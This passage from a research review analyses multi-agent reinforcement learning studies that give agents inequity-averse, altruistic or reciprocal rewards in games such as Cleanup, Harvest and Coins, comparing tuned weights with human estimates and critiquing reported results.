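uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α · (1/(N−1)) · Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β · (1/(N−1)) · Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0),

where N is the number of agents and the sums run over all the others. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, an apple adds 1 to the tally when the agent eats it. It still counts for 0.89 one step later, 0.32 after ten steps and 0.10 after twenty. In the example, the second agent is ahead by only 0.11 at step 11, instead of by a whole apple.

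An apple adds to the agent's own reward once, but the inequality it creates brings a penalty at every step until the tally fades. The same values of α and β can therefore have a much larger effect here than in a laboratory game.

The tally also counts only past rewards, so an agent that has spent fifty steps cleaning the river seems badly off even if apples are about to grow for it. Hughes and colleagues admit that relying on outcomes instead of predictions causes problems in games with a lot of chance. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* replaces the tally with the total reward each agent goes on to earn, and reports higher collective returns and more equality than with inequity-averse agents in both Cleanup and Harvest. Its formula also adds altruism, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from counting future rewards.

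### Work in one game, restraint in the other

Cleanup tests whether agents will work for others. At each step, new waste appears in the river with a probability of one half, until waste covers 40% of it.

Harvest tests whether agents can avoid eating apples faster than they regrow. It has no river, and the probability that an empty spot grows a new apple depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The probability is 5% per step with three or more apples nearby, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. An empty spot therefore takes an average of 20 steps to regrow an apple in a dense patch and 200 steps next to a single apple. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gains one point and destroys the patch for the rest of the episode.

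Five agents play each game. Each sees a window of 15 by 15 squares and learns separately from the others. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 point to fire a beam that fines another agent 50 points. Nobody receives the 50 points, so every fine lowers the collective return by 51 points, the value of 51 apples.

Hughes and colleagues first checked that the two games were social dilemmas. In Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean, and in Harvest they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. They then compared the rewards of cooperators and defectors. In both games, an individual agent earned more reward by defecting, but everyone did worse if all defected.

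### Guilt solves Cleanup and envy sustains Harvest

Selfish agents failed in both games. Hughes and colleagues then tested the two halves of the formula separately, giving guilt to some groups and envy to others.

In Cleanup, groups in which all five agents had guilt achieved a high collective return, and two of the agents consistently cleaned large amounts of waste. Envy brought no improvement. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, while envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the others when they took too much, which kept the apples from running out.

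The difference comes from what an agent can do to reduce inequality. An agent that is ahead in Cleanup can clean, which produces apples for the others and quickly shrinks its penalty. In Harvest, being ahead depends largely on who happens to be standing near apples, so the penalty gives little guidance. Fining is more useful in Harvest because it discourages overeating as it happens, whereas fining someone in Cleanup does not clean the river.

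Hughes and colleagues describe the cooperation in Harvest as grossly inefficient, because the group lost huge amounts of reward to fines. The envious groups therefore look much more successful when judged by the number of apples eaten than by their collective return.

In the most informative experiment, Hughes and colleagues changed only the timing of the inequality penalty. When they delayed it, guilt no longer helped in Cleanup and envy no longer helped in Harvest. The penalty had been giving agents an early signal of harm that would come later. This suggests that agents better at connecting actions with distant consequences would need the penalty less, at least where selfishness eventually hurts the selfish agent too.

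Hughes and colleagues also offer a short calculation to explain why guilt works. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns a smaller amount c, whatever the others do. In a large group where a share s cooperates, a defector is ahead of the average by s(d − c), so guilt reduces its utility to

d − β · s · (d − c).

Cooperating is better if this is less than c, which requires β · s to be greater than 1. Since s can't exceed 1, β must be above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for people. Yet the best β that Hughes and colleagues found was 0.05. Their argument therefore holds only if the repeated penalties from the fading tally make up the difference.

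Three smaller games came closer to laboratory experiments. In each, two agents sat in separate rooms with apples and a button. Selfish agents did not press it. Agents with guilt pressed a button that gave the other agent extra apples, and also one that sent away their own uneaten apples. Agents with envy pressed a button that destroyed a better-off agent's apples, which is levelling down, because it reduced inequality without benefiting anyone. Hughes and colleagues compare the giving with that of people in the dictator game, most of whom offer between 10% and 50%. The two are similar only in that both give something, and the formula makes this almost certain once the weight is large enough.

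### Exploitable agents

Groups of agents solved Cleanup through guilt only when a large part of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that such agents are "quite exploitable". If an agent starts cleaning whenever it gets ahead, others can benefit without ever cleaning.

When Hughes and colleagues submitted the work to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, one reviewer asked what such agents were for. The reviewer argued that if a designer controls every agent, rewarding them all for the group's total seems simpler, and that if the designer controls only some, guilt leaves those agents open to exploitation. The reviewer added that if the aim is to explain how such preferences could evolve, the experiments should show what each type of agent earns in a mixed group. A second reviewer suspected "cherry-picking" because the results came from selected games and settings, but viewed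 the paper more favourably after reading the reply.

Exploitation is the most serious of these questions for anyone who wants to use such agents, because outside the laboratory they will meet partners that their designer did not train. Envious agents have some protection, since they can fine free riders, but only where the environment provides a way to punish, and with the drawback seen in Harvest.

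### Unequal roles

All the agents in Cleanup have the same abilities and earn the same reward for an apple, so a gap between two agents' tallies is a fair sign that the one with more has behaved more selfishly. When agents have different roles, the one with the higher tally can be the less selfish of the two.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate this with two prisoners, the second of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The first prisoner serves 1 year if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 0 for defecting alone and 3 for cooperating alone. The second serves 6, 7, 5 and 8 years respectively.

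If both prisoners cooperate, the first serves 1 year and the second serves 6. If the second defects instead, the first serves 3 years and the second serves 5, so the gap shrinks from five years to two. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, defecting raises the second prisoner's utility by 1 + 3α, compared with 1 for a selfish prisoner. Guilt does not deter the second prisoner from defecting, because they serve the longer sentence in all four outcomes.

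Demir and colleagues found related problems in trained agents. In their version of Harvest, five agents earned 1.5 points per apple and five earned 0.5. A beam removed its target from the game for 25 steps instead of imposing a fine. With the inequity-aversion formula, the low-reward agents fell behind, received heavy penalties and stopped moving, which left the remaining apples to the others. A second formula penalised any departure from equal rewards, measured as an angle. Under that formula, the low-reward agents kept playing but aimed their beams at the high-reward ones. All the agents fired about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game.

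The correction is to judge each agent against its own record. Demir and colleagues replace the tally in the penalty with

êᵢ(t) = (eᵢ(t) − lowest eᵢ so far) / (highest eᵢ so far − lowest eᵢ so far),

which always lies between 0 and 1. Applied to the prisoners' sentences, the same idea gives both of them 0.67 when they cooperate. A lone defector gets 1 and the betrayed partner gets 0, whichever of them defects, so defecting now brings guilt for either one.

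Rescaling changes the size of the penalty as well as its direction. Between two prisoners without previous convictions, one who defects alone saves one year and ends up three years better off than the other. The guilt penalty outweighs this saving if β is above ⅓. After rescaling, the gap is 1 instead of 3 but the defector still saves a full year, so β would have to be above 1. A designer who rescales therefore has to increase the weights too.

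Demir and colleagues multiply the weights by a factor chosen for each type of agent. In Harvest, the factors were 4 for low-paid agents and 6 for high-paid ones, according to the appendix of *Fairness over Equality*. They compare this to progressive taxation, arguing that agents with more influence should meet a higher standard. That view may be reasonable, but it is a moral judgement that did not come from the human experiments or the training.

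With these changes, both types of agent in Harvest cooperated more, and the agents with lower rewards stopped singling out those with higher rewards. The changes also helped in Coins, a two-agent game in which an agent earns 1 point for taking the other's coin and the other normally loses 2. When one agent earned more per coin than the other, selfish agents took every coin they could reach and averaged about zero points. Plain inequity aversion led to partial cooperation, and with the corrected version both agents learned to collect only their own coins.

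The rescaling corrects for harmless differences in reward, but it can also hide a disadvantage that other agents have caused, because it measures each agent's range from what that agent has achieved. If others keep an agent away from the apples so that it eats only one every hundred steps, its highest tally is about 1. Just after eating, it scores 1 on the new scale, the same as an agent that eats often scores at its peak.

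### Agents that cannot see each other's rewards

Demir and colleagues also let agents rely on local information, but require nearby agents to share their tallies. Mohamed and colleagues remove that requirement. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do but receives only its own reward. It learns to predict its own reward from experience, then uses the same prediction to estimate the others' rewards. For example, an agent that has learned that eating an apple earns 1 point assumes that another agent earns 1 point when it eats one. The agent uses these estimates in the same fading tally and Fehr-Schmidt penalties.

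Their most successful inequity-averse agents also use a look-ahead, which adds to an agent's tally what it can expect to earn from its current position. An agent cleaning the river then gets credit for the apples that will soon grow.

Mohamed and colleagues tested this in Cleanup with five agents, a version of Harvest with seven, and Escape Room with five. In Escape Room, each agent can stay put, pull a lever or go to a door. An agent loses 1 point each time it pulls the lever. If at least three agents pull it at the same step, the door opens and each agent at the door earns 10. The best possible total is 17, when three agents pull the lever and two go to the door. The table gives averages over eight training runs, with the return of the worst-off agent in brackets.

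| Game | Selfish agents | Inequity-averse, true rewards | Inequity-averse, estimated rewards and look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | −0.3 (−0.3) | 17 (−1) | 17 (−1) |
| Cleanup | 248 (5) | 964 (96) | 1,353 (252) |
| Harvest | 211 (28) | −1,935 (−771) | 271 (0.3) |

In Escape Room, both kinds of inequity-averse agents reached the maximum total reward, but the same three agents pulled the lever and took the loss every time. The formula does not prevent this because its tally restarts with each episode. Mohamed and colleagues therefore added a tally that carries over between episodes and reduces the value of further gains to an agent that has been ahead. The worst-off agent then earned 1.3 points per episode instead of losing 1, while the total fell to about 13. The agents had learned to share the job but not to take turns. Each pulled the lever at the first step with a probability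 of about 0.35, and exactly three of them did so in 18% of episodes, as often as if they had chosen independently.

In Cleanup, agents with less information did better, which was the most surprising result. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the true rewards were misleading because an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that saw the true rewards stopped eating altogether. This is another case of levelling down, in a game where everyone could have eaten. Tuning then selected a weak penalty, which produced less cooperation.

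However, the improvement in Cleanup is better evidence for looking ahead than for withholding information about rewards, which probably wasn't what helped. Only the agents with estimated rewards had the look-ahead. Without it, they produced about half as much, which was less than the agents with true rewards produced.

Looking ahead can also make agents do worse. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to 15 by 15 squares, the size Hughes and colleagues had used, the inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead earned nothing in Cleanup. Agents with true rewards earned 573 without the look-ahead and nothing with it. The reward estimates were still accurate, but the agents could no longer judge how good another agent's position was, and they reacted to gaps that did not exist.

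True rewards did better than estimated ones only in Harvest, and there only for altruistic agents, which produced up to 744 points with true rewards and at most 416 with estimated ones. In one altruistic group with true rewards, a single agent took about 560 of the 657 points. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards did far worse than selfish ones because in some runs they fined each other heavily. Their average was −1,935, but the 95% interval extends more than 4,500 points in each direction, so the average is a poor indication of a typical run.

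Agents with the estimated rewards avoided that disaster, and their total of 271 was above the selfish agents' 211. But their worst-off agent ended with almost nothing, compared with 28 in the selfish group. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that ignored others' rewards and only had their own reward rescaled. Their total was 302, and the worst-off agent got 31. There is no sign that disliking inequality helped in this version of Harvest.

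That result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that a single envious agent could sustain Harvest. Envy can evidently keep order in one version of the game and cause conflict in another. The fines were the same size in both studies, but the map, the number of agents and the learning algorithm all differed.

### Are the weights human?

If the formula made agents human-like, as Hughes and colleagues hoped, one might expect the best weights to resemble those estimated from people and to stay roughly the same across games.

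| Weights | Envy α | Guilt β |
|---|---|---|
| People, average of published estimates | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| De Jong and colleagues, bargaining | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Hughes and colleagues, strongest results | 5 | 0.05 |
| Demir and colleagues, Coins | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Demir and colleagues, Harvest | 3 | 0.05 |
| Mohamed and colleagues, Escape Room with five agents | 0 | 1 |
| Mohamed and colleagues, Cleanup with three agents | 0 | 0.03 |

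Only the bargaining agents' weights come close to the human averages, and de Jong and colleagues set those weights in advance. The weights in the other rows come from tuning. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents an envy weight about eleven times the human average and a guilt weight less than a sixth of the human average. A person with these weights would reject any ultimatum offer below about 4.5 out of 10 and give nothing in a dictator game.

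In Escape Room, the tuned weights are 0 for envy and 1 for guilt, the reverse of the pattern that Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The envy weight is 0 because an agent that pulls the lever ends up 11 points behind each agent that leaves, so any envy would punish it for helping. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) notes that Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out a guilt weight this high as implausible.

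None of this proves that the agents are unlike people, because the fading tally changes what the weights mean. A β of 0.05 that applies on dozens of steps may have more effect than a β of 0.33 that applies once. But this also undermines any claim that the agents are human-like because they use a human formula. The formula has the same form, but the designers chose the weights that worked best in each game.

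In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) also tried to set the strength of their agents' guilt from human data. They used data from 40 participants who chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes on behalf of a partner, and rated their happiness during the task. Guilt here means feeling worse about a partner's bad outcome when one's own choice caused it, rather than feeling bad about being ahead. They estimated its weight at 1.118 and trained agents with a penalty of 1.118 times the partner's shortfall. These agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, compared with 48.4% for people. Agents trained with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 chose it 10.1%, 15.0% and 39.8% of the time.

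Mehta and Shah's results do not support their conclusion that human data can set the scale of such a penalty. The standard error of the human weight is 7.39, so the 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16 and includes every weight they tried. The human weight is in happiness points per bad outcome, while the agents' penalty multiplies an amount of money, so there is no reason for the same number to suit both. An agent that chose at random would pick the safe option 50% of the time, which is closer to the human rate than the calibrated agents came. Mehta and Shah also did only one training run for each weight.

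A better test would compare how people and agents behave from moment to moment in the same game, including who cleans, who fines whom and how they react to a free rider. A single overall rate could too easily match by accident.

### How far gridworld results reach

Gridworlds are useful for showing that something is possible and for finding out why. Researchers have more control over the agents' preferences than any experiment with people allows, so they can change one part of the reward, rerun the training and see what happens. This is how Hughes and colleagues discovered that timing mattered and how Mohamed and colleagues traced a collapse to the look-ahead.

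Results from these simulations are a poor guide to what the same reward will do in other settings. Even the number of agents can determine the outcome. In the experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, inequity-averse agents with true rewards scored 820 points in Cleanup with three agents, 964 with five and 345 with seven. In Harvest with nine agents, they scored −12,818. Agents with estimated rewards and the look-ahead, which had avoided bad results with seven agents, scored −5,735 with nine.

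The length of training can also affect the results. When Mohamed and colleagues doubled it for agents with memory and a limited view in Harvest, most of the groups without access to true rewards hardly changed, but one inequity-averse group collapsed into firing at each other. The group had shown no sign of this at the usual stopping point.

Most of these agents also trained and played only with each other, and none played with people. In Cleanup, a guilty agent learns the value of cleaning among partners who will clean in return. The experiments do not show how it would treat a person who needs help and can't return the favour, or a person who has noticed that it always cleans.

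## Simulated agents that are altruistic or reciprocal

An inequity-averse agent has a reason to help another agent only while it is ahead. An altruistic agent drops that condition and counts the other's reward as partly its own. The plainest version is the one that Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave to agents learning in pairs:

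Uᵢ = (1 − w) · rᵢ + w · rⱼ,

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward and rⱼ is its partner's. At w = 0 the agent is selfish, at w = ½ it values both rewards equally, and at w = 1 it ignores its own.

### Help with coordination, exposure to exploitation

In a stag hunt, two players choose between hunting a stag, which works only if both take part, and gathering mushrooms, which is safe. In the basic experiment, joint hunters earned 2 each, a gatherer earned 1 whatever the other did, and a lone hunter lost an amount that varied between runs. Neither player gains by abandoning a joint hunt, so their interests do not conflict as they do in a prisoner's dilemma. However, both may still gather mushrooms if each doubts that the other will hunt.

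Suppose a lone hunter loses 2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it expects its partner to hunt with probability above 0.75. At w = ½ the threshold falls to 0.375, because the agent also counts the loss to a partner left to hunt alone. Agents that start with random moves hunt about half the time at first, so two selfish learners would tend towards gathering mushrooms and two prosocial ones towards hunting the stag.

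Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's w widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. In their two-player experiments, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. A designer who controls one agent and cares only about its earnings may therefore still want to make it altruistic.

The benefit is less reliable in larger groups. On a star-shaped network of five agents, making the central agent prosocial greatly improved the chance that everyone would hunt, but when all five played with each other, one prosocial agent had little influence. In a weak-link game, where the member who works least determines how well a project succeeds, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. A single prosocial agent also had little effect in a grid version where the stag chased whichever agent was nearest. During early random exploration, the chased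 agent kept meeting the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

The same reward fails in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If its partner cooperates, an agent with w = ½ gets a reward of 3 for cooperating and 2.5 for defecting. If its partner defects, it gets 2.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The agent therefore always cooperates, and a selfish partner learns to defect, which gives the partner a payoff of 5 each round and the agent 0. In the stag hunt, a selfish player does best by hunting with a partner who reliably hunts, but in the prisoner's dilemma it does best by defecting against a partner who reliably cooperates. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this problem and suggest conditional strategies for such games.

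They also avoid weights above ½, the only weights at which the agent might give up more of its own reward than its partner gains, lowering the total.

Two strong altruists can also end up in deadlock. *Altruistic Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving with Sparse Rewards* (Geary and Gouk, 2020) considers a car that needs to change lanes and another that is already in the target lane. Whichever goes first earns 1 and the other earns 0. If both have w = 1, each waits for the other. More generally, the two cars agree on who goes first only if one weight is above ½ and the other is below it, so half of all possible pairs of weights lead to conflict. A revised formula that uses both drivers' weights reduces this share to 39%, but it assumes that each driver knows how altruistic the other is.

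### Social value orientation as a target

Psychologists often express the weight on another person as an angle, from 0° for someone who counts only their own payoff, through 45° for equal weights, to 90° for someone who counts only the other's. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this angle into a target. They first measure how rewards are actually divided,

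θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and then give the agent

Uᵢ = rᵢ − w · |θ* − θ|,

where θ* is the agent's social value orientation and w is the strength of the penalty for missing it. They smooth the rewards over time, as Hughes and colleagues did. If an agent earns 10 and the others average 5, θ is about 27°. If all earn the same, it is 45°.

This reward differs from altruism in ways that its name does not make clear. The angle depends only on proportions, so one apple each scores the same as a hundred apples each, and only the agent's reward for its own apples makes it prefer the hundred. A 45° agent is penalised for having less than the others as well as for having more, which makes it closer to an inequity-averse agent than to a prosocial one. Even a 0° agent, which McKee and colleagues treat as selfish, is not indifferent to others. Their earnings move the angle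 away from its target, so the formula, read literally, gives the agent an incentive to reduce them.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average, with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. An equality score of 1 means everyone earned the same.

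| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Groups of uniformly altruistic agents earned a lot in total but shared it unequally. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some agents had to eat them. Most settled into supporting the group, while a few specialised in eating, against their own preferences.

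The mixed populations with an average of 75° did much better in Cleanup, and McKee and colleagues attribute this to their diversity. But there was no uniform population at 75°, so the improvement may come from the average rather than the mixture. A 75° agent wants the others to earn about 3.7 times as much as it does, so it still has some reason to collect apples for itself. They tested both uniform and mixed populations only at an average of 45°, where mixing made little difference. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with slightly higher median earnings in HarvestPatch when the average was high, but it had no clear effect in Cleanup.

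The targets shaped how individual agents behaved. In a mixed population, agents with higher angles removed more waste and went to the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often left the last apple in a patch alone.

Unlike these agents, the trained agents in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) played with people. Each participant played Coins with four of them. The study examines how warm and how competent an agent seems to the person playing with it, which can't be determined from collective return.

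### Altruism with a fairness term

A weighted sum treats ten apples for one agent and none for the other as equal to five each, if the weights are equal. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* replaces the sum with a function that economists use for goods that are poor substitutes for each other:

Uᵢ = (a · Rᵢ^ρ + (1 − a) · Rⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the totals that the two agents go on to earn, with later rewards discounted. At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum. Lower values of ρ make lopsided outcomes worse. With a = ½, the split of 10 and 0 is worth 5 at ρ = 1 but only 2.5 at ρ = ½, while an even split is worth 5 in both cases.

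Tuning produced surprisingly selfless agents. The best value of a was 0.3 in both games, so each agent valued its partner's reward more than twice as much as its own. The best ρ was 0.2 in Cleanup and 0.6 in Harvest. An agent free to divide ten apples would keep about 2.6 with the Cleanup settings and about 1.1 with the Harvest settings, so the fairness term moves the division only part of the way towards an even split.

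Two agents played each game. In the main Cleanup experiment, attempts to clean failed half the time. The table gives the pair's total reward per 1,000 steps.

| Agents | Cleanup | Runs in which both cleaned | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism with fairness | 310 | 9 of 10 | 720 |
| Rewarded for the group's average | 180 | 0 of 10 | 580 |
| Selfish | 120 | 0 of 10 | 490 |
| Inequity-averse | 140 | 2 of 10 | 430 |

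The Cleanup result is stronger, since the Harvest comparison used only one random seed. In ordinary Cleanup, where cleaning always worked, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 for the inequity-averse pairs.

In experiments that varied one parameter at a time, more altruism led to more cleaning in Cleanup, while a stronger preference for fairness left the amount of cleaning unchanged but divided it more evenly. When agents gave their own reward almost no weight, equality fell sharply, much as it did among McKee and colleagues' uniformly altruistic agents. In Harvest, altruism accounted for nearly all of the effect, and changing ρ from 1 to −1 made no noticeable difference. The agents also tended not to punish free riders. This matters little when both agents have the same preferences, but a partner without those preferences could exploit them.

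### Widening another agent's choices

All these reward functions require the designer to know the other agent's reward, and nobody can supply that number when the other agent is a person. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposes rewarding the helper for keeping the other agent's options open instead. Most goals are easier to reach from a position with many options, so more choice should help the other agent even when its goal is unknown.

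They measure choice in three ways. The most direct is to count the positions that the other agent, the leader, could reach within a given number of steps. Where there are too many to count, they use entropy, a measure of how widely the leader's possible future positions are spread. The third measure, which takes the least computation, is the entropy of the leader's next move alone. It is 2 bits if four moves are equally likely and 0 if one move is certain.

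In one test, the leader was behind a door that only the helper could open, by standing on a switch. A helper that looked far enough ahead held the door open, although it got no reward for the apple the leader was seeking on the other side. In another test, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. A helper that looked far ahead kept out of the way. One that counted the leader's choices over a short horizon but put a high weight on the future blocked the entrance and kept the leader from the apple, because the leader would have had few moves in the corridor.

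In one larger game, two agents had to stand beside an apple to collect it, and the helper raised the leader's reward to about the level achieved by a helper trained directly on that reward. In another, a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader better than helpers that shared its reward, probably because the amount of choice available to the leader changes at every step, whereas the leader is rarely caught.

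The larger games used the measure that takes the least computation, the entropy of the leader's next move. This entropy is low when the leader knows exactly where to go and high when it is lost, so a high reward may reflect indecision rather than freedom. In these experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues also computed the reward from the leader's actual policy, which would be no easier to obtain from a person than a list of their rewards. In principle, the helper could estimate the policy by watching the leader.

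### Cooperating while it pays

An agent that helps unconditionally will be exploited in a prisoner's dilemma. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, avoids this, but the agent has to see each move and know whether that move counts as cooperation, and both are difficult in a game with a thousand steps. In *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) have the agent respond to its own reward, which it always knows, instead of the partner's move.

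The designer first trains two policies by letting copies play each other. In one set of training runs, each agent's reward includes its partner's, which produces a cooperative policy. In the other, each agent gets only its own, which produces a selfish policy. Simulated games then show what the agent typically earns when both cooperate and what it earns when it cooperates with a defector. The threshold lies between them:

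T = (1 − s) · (reward when both cooperate) + s · (reward when only the agent cooperates),

where s sets how lenient the agent is. During play, the agent follows the cooperative policy while its average reward is above T, and the selfish policy otherwise.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, setting s at 0.05 gives a threshold of 2.85. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent averages 3. If its partner then defects, the average falls to 2.73, and the agent defects in the next round. If the partner cooperates in that round, the agent earns 5, its average rises to 2.92 and it returns to cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize". If the partner keeps defecting, the agent does too, and both earn 1 a round.

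The strategy has two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players get the mutual-cooperation payoff. A partner that keeps the agent's average below the threshold gets no more than the mutual-defection payoff. Both guarantees hold only if long-run averages do not depend on how the game started, which excludes games where an early mistake can do permanent damage, such as destroying the last apples. The second guarantee also does not cover a partner that defects only rarely. In the example, a partner could defect in just under 5% of rounds without ever provoking a response, and would get about 3.1 a round instead of 3. Making the agent less lenient closes this gap but causes more false alarms.

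The first test was a fishing game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1, but one that swims across and matures is worth 3 to the agent on the far side. Cooperating means leaving the young fish alone. The threshold agents cooperated with cooperators and quickly stopped cooperating with agents that caught everything.

### When outcomes mislead

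The second test used a version of the video game Pong in which scoring earns 1 point and takes 2 from the other player, so the players' combined score is highest when neither ever scores. In a riskier variant, the other player loses 20 points, but only one time in ten. The average loss is the same, but a player may concede several times before losing any points.

The comparison was with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an earlier strategy by the same researchers. Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative policy, this forward-looking strategy estimates how much the partner stands to gain, adds that to a running debt, and retaliates once the debt is large enough.

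| | Ordinary Pong | Risky Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold strategy: partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting | 3.3 | −5.7 |
| Threshold strategy: result against a defector, relative to mutual defection | −4.6 | −12.2 |
| Forward-looking strategy: partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Forward-looking strategy: result against a defector, relative to mutual defection | −5.2 | −3.1 |

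In ordinary Pong, the two strategies did about equally well, and the threshold strategy takes far less computation. In the risky version, the threshold agent detected defection too late, and its partner did better by defecting. The games lasted 1,000 steps. In a long enough game, luck would average out and the guarantees would apply, but an agent that needs thousands of steps to detect defection offers little protection in shorter interactions.

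Bad luck can also make an innocent partner look guilty. Suppose a person divides money by choosing one of two dice, a fair one that usually gives an even split and an unfair one that rarely does. If the fair die produces an uneven split, the threshold agent counts that against the person, even though the choice was kind. According to Peysakhovich and Lerer, people who played this game also relied heavily on the outcome. That seems to conflict with Offerman's experiment, where far fewer people retaliated when a random device had caused the harm, but in the dice game a person had still chosen the die and could be blamed.

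### Matching a partner's niceness

The threshold agent switches between two fixed policies. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put reciprocity into the reward instead, so that the agent learns how to reciprocate while it plays. They train two kinds of agent together. An innovator learns selfishly from the environment's reward. An imitator gets the same reward plus a penalty for being more or less nice than the innovator:

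intrinsic reward = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²,

where N is a running total of how nice each agent has recently been, with older actions fading.

In one version, the designer decides which actions count as nice. These are removing waste in Cleanup and picking apples that have other apples nearby in Harvest. In the other version, the imitator learns to measure niceness. It estimates its own future reward twice, once from the innovator's situation alone and once from the situation and the action together, and takes the difference as the action's niceness. In Coins, this measure averaged −0.35 for taking the other player's coins and almost exactly zero for all other actions.

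One innovator played Cleanup and Harvest with four imitators. In both games, the group earned much more than five selfish agents did. In Cleanup, the innovator went to the river from time to time, and several imitators joined it. The innovator remained selfish throughout, but the imitators now cleaned more when it cleaned and less when it didn't.

Two further tests support this explanation. In the first, Eccles and colleagues made imitators copy the innovator's general style of play without rewarding them for matching its niceness. The group did no better than selfish agents, because this kind of copying develops over many episodes and does not respond to what the innovator has just done. In the second, they took a trained innovator and let copies of it continue learning together without imitators. Cleaning soon collapsed, because the innovator had learned to cooperate only with agents that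 reciprocate.

The reward resembles the contribution schedules of human conditional cooperators, but people mostly match the group average imperfectly, and their contributions decay. Here, four agents try to match a single leader exactly, and the leader benefits from setting a good example. The leader's separate role is built into the design, because if all five agents were imitators, the penalty would be zero whether they all cleaned or all did nothing.

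The learned measure scores each action against what the innovator usually does in the same situation, so if its estimates are accurate, the innovator's scores average zero. An innovator that always spares the imitator's coins therefore scores no better on average than one that always takes them. The measure detects departures from habit, and it works because a learning agent's habits keep varying. It also assumes that both agents have the same options and payoffs, which rules out games with unequal roles. In Coins, both kinds of imitator did better than selfish agents but worse than approximate Markov tit-for-tat had done in earlier work. Tit-for-tat probably did better because it switches between full cooperation and full defection, which gives a partner a clearer signal to learn from.

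### Reciprocity without beliefs

Neither method uses the belief-based utility functions of Rabin or of Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger. The threshold agent has no preference for returning kindness. It retaliates because its designer wrote a rule, and it does not maximise anything when it switches policies. The imitator has a preference for matching a score rather than for returning kindness.

Part of the reason is that a belief-based reward would be hard to compute. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that an ideal agent might track the probabilities of everything hidden from it, but that this is often too hard to compute. A belief-based reward would also require the agent to estimate what its partner expects of it, at every step and while both are still learning. The imitators' measure avoids part of this problem by using an average of the partner's past behaviour instead of the list of options the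 partner turned down.

The aims differ too. Economists wanted to explain why people reciprocate even when they will never meet again. These designers wanted to make cooperation more rewarding for partners, and predictable retaliation is enough for that. A partner learning by trial and error responds to how retaliation affects its reward, whatever the motive behind it.

### Warm glow under other names

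No agent described so far has an explicit warm-glow reward, meaning a reward for the act of giving itself. Geary and Gouk build on pure altruism, which they say Andreoni and John Miller distinguished from duty and reciprocal altruism. Judging by its name, duty altruism seems the closest of the three to warm glow.

A likely reason is that researchers use these games to study how cooperation arises, and rewarding agents for removing waste would solve Cleanup by building the answer into the reward. A designer who can specify the helpful act in advance also has little need for a theory of social preferences.

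The imitator with a hand-written measure is the closest to Andreoni's warm-glow donor. In Cleanup, its score counts the pieces of waste it removes, whether or not any apples grow as a result. Suppose the innovator's score is 5 and the imitator's is 3. Removing one more piece cuts the imitator's penalty from 4 to 1, so it is rewarded for the act itself. Once the scores are level, however, further cleaning is penalised, whereas Andreoni's donor would go on enjoying it.

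In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) make giving an explicit action and do not add a warm-glow reward for it. Their agents can reward or fine each other, with a deduction from their own reward each time they do. The researchers train the part of an agent that decides on gifts using the environment's reward minus this deduction. They ignore gifts received so that agents do not learn to pass gifts back and forth for no purpose.

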